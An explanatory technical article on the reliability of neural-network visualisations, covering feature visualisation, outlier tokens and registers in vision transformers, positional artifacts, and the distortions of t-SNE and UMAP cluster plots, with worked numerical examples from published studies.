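The table shows two units, each with a single input, x, between 0 and 1. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1.

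| Input x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A stays at 0 until the middle and then rises in a straight line, while unit B rises first and then stays at 1. Both are simple enough for a small network with ReLUs to compute. Their extremes are consistent with the same visualisation, but at x = 0.5 one is fully off and the other fully on. Any guess for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. (Giving the flat parts a slight slope would make each extreme unique and change little else.)

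The same is true in general. For any unit and any rule that predicts activations from the unit's extremes, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least half the range of activations. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than that, so knowing which inputs produce the extremes doesn't guarantee a smaller worst-case error than knowing the range alone.

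Extra knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can they predict its value, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer its maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
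| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

In the one-dimensional example, the slopes reach 2. If the researcher knew that the slope never exceeded 1, they could work out every value, because only a straight line could rise from 0 to 1 over that distance.

Two different linear functions can have the same highest and lowest points, even with only two pixels. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. A penalty can bias a synthesised image, but Geirhos and colleagues note that it could help here. If a linear unit computes w·x and the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of x, the maximum is at x = w/λ, so the synthesised image is a picture of the weights.

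The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units with misleading visualisations. They point out that the argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since two functions can share their five highest points and differ elsewhere. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on extremes alone, but it is not a reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images.

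### Tests with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) measured how well the images help people predict what activates part of a network. Participants saw the synthesised images that activated it most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

Participants who saw synthesised images were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those who saw strongly activating photographs instead were more accurate, faster and more confident. The advantage of photographs held in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for hand-picked and randomly picked units. With only one synthesised image as a reference, accuracy fell to 65 per cent, and a single photograph was again more informative.

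The synthesised images clearly contain information about the units. But the task was fairly easy, because one of the two photographs produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Someone who knew only that a unit prefers fur to metal could often choose correctly. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people could predict intermediate activations, which are far more common.

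Photographs may also have an advantage in this task because the participants had to judge photographs. The comparison is still fair, since researchers usually want to know how a unit responds to photographs. In a 2021 follow-up, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. Geirhos and colleagues report that the follow-up also found that people predicted activations better from natural images, and that it found no evidence that synthesised images gave a better causal understanding than simple alternatives.

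That second result bears on one of the main arguments for synthesising images. A photograph that activates a unit contains many things besides the cause of the activation, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimisation separates the cause from things that merely appear with it. This is sensible in principle, because optimisation should add grass to an image only if grass raises the activation. A generator or a natural-image penalty weakens the argument by bringing back things that merely appear with the cause.

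People's above-chance success doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows them to guess correctly for particular units. Units that behave more linearly might be easier to guess. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using human results for 84 units of Inception-V1. People did better on units for which the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path of the optimisation, showed no relationship with human performance. Geirhos and colleagues regard the evidence as preliminary.

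### Forming hypotheses

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and recommend combining it with other tools. They also warn that an optimised image usually shows only one of the things a unit responds to.

One of their examples shows how the combination can work. The standard method produced an image for one unit with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture became a better explanation. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

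The first image was misleading, but it led to a specific idea that the later images and photographs could correct. Rewarding variety can also mislead, because it can make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. Photographs were therefore needed to check both the similarities and the differences between the images.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always with other methods, such as looking at photographs from the dataset. This seems right, because a synthesised image can suggest with very little effort that a unit detects fur, and a wrong suggestion does little harm if somebody then tests it on new photographs.

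### Newer methods

Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) stops the image from filling up with fine stripes by fixing the strength of every wave in it. According to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), it sets these strengths to those of a typical image and optimises only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves lie. But the mixture of coarse and fine detail is then the same for every unit, so it does not show which mixture a particular unit responds to most.

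MACO images can still be hard to recognise, even for the network used to synthesise them. When Görgün and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on images synthesised for its own classes, it assigned only 29 per cent of the MACO images and 21 per cent of those from the standard method to the intended class. They attribute these low rates to irrelevant features in the images.

VITAL aligns distributions of activations instead of maximising one activation. It collects reference photographs that belong to a class or activate a unit, records the activations of each channel in a few layers, and adjusts the synthesised image until its activations have a similar distribution. It matches values by rank. If a channel has activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the synthesised image, and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference, the targets become 8, 2 and 4. The largest value moves towards the largest reference value,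 wherever that was in the photograph. An image that repeats the same eye everywhere has too many high values in one channel, so the method discourages it.

The ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images to the intended class. CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognised 67 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of MACO's images and 69 per cent of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also described VITAL's images more accurately in their own words.

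The reference photographs may be responsible for much of this large improvement in legibility. If a unit responds only to grass and its reference photographs all show cows on grass, aligning the distributions will tend to add a cow to the image. To reduce this risk, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, but they estimate relevance with a saliency method, so the result depends on that method being right. In another test, participants judged how well the images for inner units matched photographs that strongly activate those units. VITAL had an advantage there because it fits its images to photographs of that kind.

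Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and nudge each step towards a higher activation. Instead of searching for a single maximum, they aim to draw samples from

p(x) × exp(βa(x)),

up to a constant, where p(x) is the generator's distribution of natural images and β sets the strength of the nudge. This should avoid the atypical images found at a maximum. For 100 features of DINOv3, four human raters scored how clearly each set of four images expressed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, at similar levels of activation.

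The raters judged how clear the images were, but nobody checked whether the common idea was the one the feature detects. A good generator makes clear images whatever the feature is. Zhou and colleagues accept that a preference for natural images can bias the result towards plausible scenes and exclude unnatural patterns that the model relies on. The main articles on their method and on VITAL do not report the similarity test that Geirhos and colleagues proposed for new methods.

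*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does report a version of it. Feature accentuation starts from a photograph, x₀, and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where h is the vector of activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the network's early processing of the image close to its processing of the photograph. The image also undergoes random crops and added noise, with the same changes applied to both versions. The result looks like the original photograph with certain details exaggerated. In one case where a network had mistaken a barber's shop for a truck, the accentuated image turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck.

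For the test, *Feature Accentuation* averages the correlations over all layers. Accentuated images scored higher than the standard method's images, and correlated with photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs correlated with each other. But the method starts from a photograph and penalises changes to internal activations, so it partly optimises what the test measures. With no penalty (λ = 0), the images moved towards ordinary feature visualisations. With a very large λ, they stayed close to the starting photograph and had excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. An unchanged photograph would also do well on such a test, although it would explain nothing about the unit.

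Passing also does not show that the added details were relevant to the original photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although that class was among those the iguana had suppressed most. They therefore mask the image to show only the regions that a saliency map marks as important for the chosen class. The saliency maps use the same scale for every photograph in a set. The mask should hide most of the false bus if the saliency map is reliable.

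*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether the images help people predict a unit's response to photographs that resemble the original but differ from the unit's strongest examples. Participants chose the more activating of two photographs 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with the strongest dataset examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The article reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but each average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 2.5-point gap between accentuated images and dataset examples is weak evidence that accentuation is better.

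## Bright patches in vision transformer feature maps

The main risk with saliency maps and synthesised images is that the method adds structure the network does not contain. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real structure as a fault in the picture. Images of vision transformer activations often contain a few very bright specks, typically in an empty part of the photograph such as the sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these specks to the network itself.

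### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, as a vector called a token. An additional token, CLS, represents the whole image. Most of the networks discussed here start by adding a vector called a position embedding to each patch's token to encode the patch's place in the grid. In every layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These weights, which add up to 1, are the network's attention.

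An attention map shows the CLS token's attention weight on each patch, usually in the last layer. A feature map shows the patches' vectors. In its simplest form, it shows only the norm (length) of each vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

### Outlier tokens

Darcet and colleagues looked mainly at the largest version of DINOv2, a network that learns from photographs without labels. The norms of its output tokens fell into two groups. Most were below 100, but 2.37 per cent were above 150, roughly ten times the norm of an ordinary token. A photograph with 256 patches would have about six of these outliers. The researchers chose the cut-off of 150 by hand, but the exact value matters little because the two groups are well separated.

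The outliers appeared only after the first third of training, which is good evidence that training produces them. They stood out from about layer 15 of the network's 40. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the work on more networks and found outliers in some small ones too, so size alone does not determine whether a network has them. These small networks included the small version of DeiT-III, which learns from labelled photographs, and the base version of OpenCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions.

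Outliers tend to occur in patches that look almost the same as their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from DINOv2 to find out what the outlier tokens contain.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position, share correct | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the photograph, share correct | 17.1% | 79.1% |
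| Type of car in the photograph, share correct | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class, share correct | 65.8% | 69.0% |

An outlier token contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does, but usually much more about the whole image. A patch of blank sky doesn't show what type of aircraft is elsewhere in the image, so if its token contains that information, it must have come from other tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

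### Adding registers

If the network lacks a separate place to store this information, adding tokens should move it out of the patches. Darcet and colleagues trained new networks with a few additional tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch and are not used in the output. The outliers disappeared from the patches of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. One register was enough to remove them from the maps, but the researchers chose to use four, which increased computation by less than 2 per cent.

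The large norms moved to the registers. In a version of DINOv2 with one register, a probe on that register identified the type of aircraft 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for outliers in the same network trained without registers. The ordinary patches hardly changed. The network therefore still does the computation, but in the registers.

Task scores improved much less than the appearance of the maps. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and its score for labelling regions of a scene on the ADE20k benchmark rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The scores for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

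The large gains from registers were in object discovery, where an algorithm called LOST compares patch vectors and draws a box around an object without labels. On the VOC 2007 photographs, the share of correct boxes rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent for OpenCLIP. LOST took OpenCLIP's vectors from a step inside attention that already filtered out the outliers, which probably explains why registers did not help.

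### Moving outliers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found the units that create the outliers. In OpenCLIP, the outliers first appear in layer 6, where fewer than ten units are consistently very active at outlier positions. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the outlier positions in many images and selected the units with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2. They call these units register neurons.

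They then changed these units' activations while the network was running. For each unit, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation at all other patches to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart. The same procedure had little effect with randomly chosen units, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' large values.

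Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image removed the bright patches from the maps without retraining. This raised DINOv2's share of correct boxes on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent for a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's result again barely changed.

Another experiment used CLIP, a related network that can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Moving outliers onto the patches containing the word reduced this attack's success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about the same as covering the word in the photograph. This confirms that the network uses little of a patch's own content when the patch's token becomes an outlier.

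Jiang and colleagues also removed the outliers altogether by setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, which reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. The network therefore uses the outliers, but it may not use the information that probes find in them. The researchers restored accuracy to 71.3 per cent by adding one fixed vector to the keys and one to the values in each attention calculation (keys determine a token's weight, and values determine what it contributes). These vectors were averages over 1,000 images, so they contained nothing specific to the photograph being classified.

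OpenCLIP's performance on this task seems to depend on a constant contribution to attention rather than on stored information about the whole image. That is a narrower role than Darcet and colleagues proposed. However, this result covers only one network and one task, and the CLS token may have obtained the same information from other patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study this question for both kinds of token in DINOv2.

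In the large version of DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominate the attention map but have ordinary norms in the output, so they distinguish high-attention tokens from high-norm ones. Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring norms in the output. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in this version shrink in the last layer, and they searched for outliers one layer earlier. An image of only the last layer could miss these outliers.

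### What a cleaner picture hides

The table below gives an invented map of 16 patches. The upper half is sky, and the four middle patches of the lower half show a dog. One sky patch is an outlier with a norm of 400. The brightness values run from 0 to 255.

| Row of four patches | Norm | Brightness without cleaning | Brightness after clipping at 80 | Brightness after replacing the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
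| 1 | 42, 40, 41, 43 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 13, 0, 6, 19 | 13, 0, 7, 20 |
| 2 | 40, 400, 42, 41 | 0, 255, 1, 1 | 0, 255, 13, 6 | 0, 13, 13, 7 |
| 3 | 45, 70, 75, 44 | 4, 21, 25, 3 | 32, 191, 223, 26 | 34, 201, 235, 27 |
| 4 | 44, 72, 78, 46 | 3, 23, 27, 4 | 26, 204, 242, 38 | 27, 215, 255, 40 |

Without cleaning, the dog is almost black. Clipping makes the dog visible, but the outlier is still slightly brighter and could be mistaken for part of an object. The last column shows the cleanest picture, produced by replacing the outlier with 42, the median of its eight neighbours. Blurring would be worse than either method. Averaging each patch with its eight neighbours would give the two middle sky patches in row 2 values of about 88 and the dog patches below them about 96, so the sky and dog would merge.

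The dog is easiest to find in the last column. But the outlier there looks like ordinary sky, even though its token may contain little information about the sky and a lot about the dog. Readers would also have no reason to suspect that the network's accuracy depends on this patch. Marking the replaced patches, or showing the uncleaned map next to the cleaned one, would avoid these problems with almost no extra work.

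Editing the picture doesn't change the network, but zeroing the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's performance by almost 16 percentage points. Passing cleaned activations to another program, such as an object detector, carries an intermediate risk, because the cleaning can remove information that the program needs.

### Grid patterns from position information

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, studied a different pattern, a grid-like texture that covers the whole feature map. It also occurs in small networks and often without unusually large norms. They attribute it to the position embeddings, for three reasons:

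- DINOv2 produces a similar texture when its input is all zeros except for the position embeddings.
- A version of DINOv2 trained without position embeddings doesn't have the texture.
- In a video, the texture stays in roughly the same place while the scene changes.

To remove it, they describe the network's output as

output ≈ f(content) + g(position) + h(content, position),

and estimate the parts from 768 random crops of each photograph. A dog's ear may be at the top left of one crop and the bottom right of another. Activations that follow the ear belong to f, and activations that stay at the top left belong to g. This takes about 100 seconds or more per image, so Yang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the cleaned output directly.

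Cleaning raised DINOv2's score on ADE20k from 47.29 to 48.66. It also raised the score of a version with registers from 48.22 to 49.34, which suggests that registers do not solve this problem.

The grid pattern is present in the activations, and training helps shape it. DINOv2 learns its position embeddings, and the original DINO shows very little visible texture even though it also has position embeddings. An untrained network would probably show some positional pattern too, because it receives the same kind of input. A comparison with random weights would help separate the effect of training from that of the input.

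It is less clear that the network uses the pattern. Yang and colleagues clean the output after the last layer, so their results cannot show whether earlier layers depend on it. They do show that other programs may need the position information. An object detector trained on the cleaned output did no better than one trained on the original until the researchers added fixed position vectors back in. With DINOv2, it then scored 81.9, compared with 81.4 without cleaning. The researchers suspect that the detector needs each patch's position to place a box around an object.

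Darcet and colleagues found a pattern that image processing had created during training. In the original DINOv2, outliers were more common in some columns of the grid than in others, so a plot of their frequency over many images showed vertical stripes. The training software had shrunk the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without first smoothing them, which gave some positions more influence than their neighbours. Correcting the resizing removed the stripes but not the outliers. The stripes were therefore present in the model and learned, even though a software flaw caused them.

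### Registers and smoother maps in current models

Registers have become common in new vision transformers. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default, and attributes its clearer attention maps mainly to the combination of registers and relative position embeddings, which encode where patches are in relation to each other.

DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, also has four registers. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies for bright patches in short training runs of the model's largest version, which has about 7 billion weights. The patches appeared in the sky and other plain areas without registers, and disappeared when registers were added. The researchers drew all versions of each image on one colour scale, so rescaling cannot explain the difference. But the score on ADE20k was 53.0 with registers and 53.2 without, and accuracy on ImageNet was 86.6 per cent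 with registers and 86.4 per cent without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the main benefit in this test was a cleaner map.

To reduce positional patterns, DINOv3 uses relative position when computing attention instead of adding position embeddings to the tokens. Training also randomly stretches or shrinks the coordinates by a factor of up to two.

Registers did not prevent another kind of outlier, in which a few channels had very large values in every patch of every image. These values grew during training. Suppressing them during training made the network worse, but removing them afterwards made little difference. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that they mostly carry no useful information after training, and recommend normalising the activations before using them.

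Long training also made DINOv3's maps noisier in a way that had nothing to do with large norms. More and more unrelated patches became similar to each other, and scores for labelling regions fell. The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a penalty during later training:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Each row of X_S is a patch vector from the current network, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the corresponding vectors from an earlier stage of training. Each product is a table of similarities between all pairs of patches, so the penalty keeps the similarities close to their earlier values while allowing the vectors to change. In an improved version, the earlier network processes the photograph at twice the resolution. Shrinking the resulting feature map gives a smoother target. This added about 2 points on ADE20k.

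DINOv3's smooth maps therefore show its activations accurately, but the researchers trained for some of that smoothness, so it isn't independent evidence that each patch vector describes its patch well. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring on smaller networks. One variant used an original DINO network as the reference. In a base-sized network, this variant made it much easier to match corresponding patches between images, but had mixed effects on how well a probe could recover a patch's appearance. In a large network, it helped the probe recover appearance from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

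## Cluster maps of activations made with t-SNE and UMAP

A heat map of a vision transformer usually shows one number per patch, so it leaves out most of what the activation vectors contain. A scatter plot of the whole vectors shows each input or token as a point, and points with similar activations should lie close together. An activation vector may have thousands of dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between vectors.

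Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP in 2018. Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together and give less weight to larger distances. Their plots often show compact clusters separated by empty space, which look like categories the network has learned.

### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. For activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, it computes

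p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²) over all k ≠ i,

which is roughly the chance that point i would choose point j as its neighbour.

The researcher chooses a perplexity, which acts as a smooth count of neighbours. It equals 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities, so a point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The software adjusts σᵢ for each point to reach the chosen perplexity. This makes σᵢ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size in the plot.

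The software then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, and defines similar probabilities for the points y₁ to yₙ on the plane:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / the sum of the same expression over all pairs.

This formula has a heavier tail than the first one. With a bell curve, exp(−d²), the weight between two points falls to 0.01 when they are 2.1 units apart, while with this formula they have to be almost 10 units apart. Moderately distant points therefore end up far apart on the plane, which makes room for clusters that would otherwise overlap. Some of the empty space between the islands therefore comes from the formula.

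Finally, the software moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities,

the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

It does this in small steps from a starting layout and stops at a local minimum, so different starting layouts can give different pictures.

UMAP links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. It then arranges the points on a plane so that their links there match this graph, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. According to the review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP is faster than t-SNE and arguably preserves more of the overall arrangement. The two methods are closely related. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) cites work by Böhm and colleagues in which strengthening the attraction between points in t-SNE gave a range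 of pictures that included UMAP's.

### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used UMAP to summarise what GoogLeNet represents. They ran a million photographs through the network and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They then used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane and drew a grid over it. For each grid cell, they averaged the original vectors of the points inside and synthesised an image to match the average. They labelled each cell with the class its average vector most supported.

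The atlas for one middle layer has animal heads in one corner. Fur appears below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. In another region, the number of fruits in the picture increases along a path. Carter and colleagues say they drew such paths on the finished map and don't know how the paths run through the original space.

Averaging can create a vector the network never computed. If half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0), for fur, and half are (0, 10), for wheels, the average is (5, 5), and the synthesised image may show furry wheels. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages, and that the settings of t-SNE or UMAP can change the atlas considerably. They also tried averaging within clusters found in the original space, which guarantees that each average lies close to real activations.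 They preferred the grid because the images from the clusters looked worse and were harder to interpret, which is a reason to use the grid for browsing but little evidence that it is more accurate.

An atlas can still lead to testable claims. A comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a cell that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the patches changed the classification to the intended class about 40 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the network uses these features, although the researchers selected the examples and tested only one network. The result does not show that the clusters were accurate. In the comparison plots, t-SNE determined only the vertical position,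 while the horizontal position showed how much more an activation supported one class than the other.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) maps the units of image networks instead of individual activations. It describes each unit by the 50 photographs that activate it most, arranges the units with UMAP, groups them with a clustering algorithm and labels the groups. The researchers chose the number of groups, 60 in one picture and 160 in others, so the number of labelled regions is not a finding about the network.

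### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly its clusters are separated. Their main argument uses a simple property of the method. If one adds the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points, then

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

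The first factor on the right appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the layouts that t-SNE can converge to.

Four points in two pairs are enough to show the consequences. In this example, the squared distance is 1 within each pair and 9 between points from different pairs. The table shows the result for a perplexity of 2 and C = 100.

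| | Original points | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a pair | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between pairs | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between pairs | 3 | 10.44 |
| Probability of choosing the partner | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Probability of choosing each of the other two | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. In the original data, points from different pairs are three times as far apart as partners, but after the shift they are only 4 per cent further apart than partners.

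The best t-SNE layout is the same in both cases. It puts each pair on a single spot, with the two spots about 2.4 units apart. This layout reproduces the probabilities exactly and has a silhouette score of 1. The plot exaggerates the separation even for the original points, and after the shift it shows the pairs as perfectly separated although they barely differ.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, whatever its size, there is an impostor dataset with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours. A plot can therefore show which points are closer together, but not how much closer.

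t-SNE also ignores any factor that multiplies all the squared distances, so it discards absolute size much as min-max scaling does. For activation maps, a shared scale is the remedy, but t-SNE has no equivalent setting.

### Weak separation and noise

Real clusters can have a low silhouette score. For example, giving each point its own extra dimension and moving it √(C/2) along that dimension adds C to every squared distance between points. A large C brings the score close to zero, but the clusters remain intact in the original dimensions.

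Random noise in many dimensions has much the same effect. Suppose two clusters have centres 20 units apart in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and every coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 1. Two points from the same cluster are typically 63.2 units apart, and two from different clusters 66.3, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. But along the line through the centres, the clusters are 20 standard deviations apart and do not overlap.

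t-SNE can find these clusters because it ignores the distance that the noise adds to every pair. Bergam and colleagues plotted two such clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The plots looked much the same throughout, although the distances became more and more nearly equal. They acknowledge that this insensitivity may be useful for filtering out noise. It becomes a problem when someone treats the width of the gap as a measure of how sharply a network distinguishes two categories.

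### An impostor and 200 nearly equidistant points

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor of a real dataset that describes each of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are practically indistinguishable. The datasets are easy to tell apart from a table of all the distances, because the clusters stand out much less in the impostor.

In another demonstration, they started from 200 points, all exactly the same distance apart, then changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. Different small changes gave very different pictures. In principle, any picture that t-SNE can produce for 200 points can come from data this close to equidistant. The demonstration shows how much t-SNE can amplify small differences, but the researchers designed the changes to produce particular pictures, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Points in high-dimensional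 data are often nearly equidistant, though, so small differences may matter a good deal in practice.

Researchers often simplify their data with principal component analysis before running t-SNE. The plots are then no longer exactly the same after a shift, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for datasets with very different degrees of separation. UMAP plots aren't exactly the same after a shift either, but those of the cells and their impostor were similar apart from the positions of the clusters. UMAP also produced very different plots for the nearly equidistant points.

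### A single added point and lost outliers

A t-SNE plot can also miss clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of all the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a principal component plot hardly changed.

The example with 2,000 noisy dimensions shows why. Two points from the same cluster are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 46 units from the overall mean. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and receives a large share of their probability. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could still change its clusters considerably.

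There was a similar effect with vectors that the language model RoBERTa had produced for 2,225 news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to connect the clusters roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Ordinary data would rarely contain so many such points, but a researcher could easily add a single central point by accident, for example by plotting the average activation vector as a reference.

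t-SNE also causes the opposite problem by hiding distant outliers. It assigns each point a total probability of 1, spread over the other points however far away they are, so the layout has to place an outlier near something. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of the region the others occupy. They prove that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, even if it is a million in the data. In their experiments, the ratio in the plot rarely exceeded 0.2.

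They tested this on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the data, and a principal component plot separated most of them from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edges. The same would probably happen to the massive activations of a language model, so a t-SNE plot could show the token that carries them as an ordinary member of a cluster.

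### The case for exploratory use

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues that t-SNE will show the clusters in data if they are sufficiently well separated. The proofs do not establish the converse, which a researcher reading a plot of activations needs, that islands in the plot correspond to clusters in the data. According to Coda and colleagues, if the clusters in the data are weak, t-SNE's early phase can even create false ones unless that phase stops in time.

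Biologists have argued about how much this matters in practice, because they routinely use such plots to identify types of cell. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with those in the plot. On average, a cell kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbours. UMAP could also make groups of cells that were all close together look the same as groups that were all far apart.

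They also fitted UMAP to data from real cells, then used the fitted map to place uniformly distributed random points. The random points formed a structure similar to that of the cells. The same problem is likely when new activations are added to an existing map, since the map may place them in existing clusters whether or not they belong there.

Chari and Pachter concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots do more harm than good, even for exploration. For their most famous argument, they used a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant plots preserved distances at least as well as the t-SNE and UMAP plots did.

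Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. The predictions were correct more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent of the time with the elephant and with a principal component plot. The cell types in the real data came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

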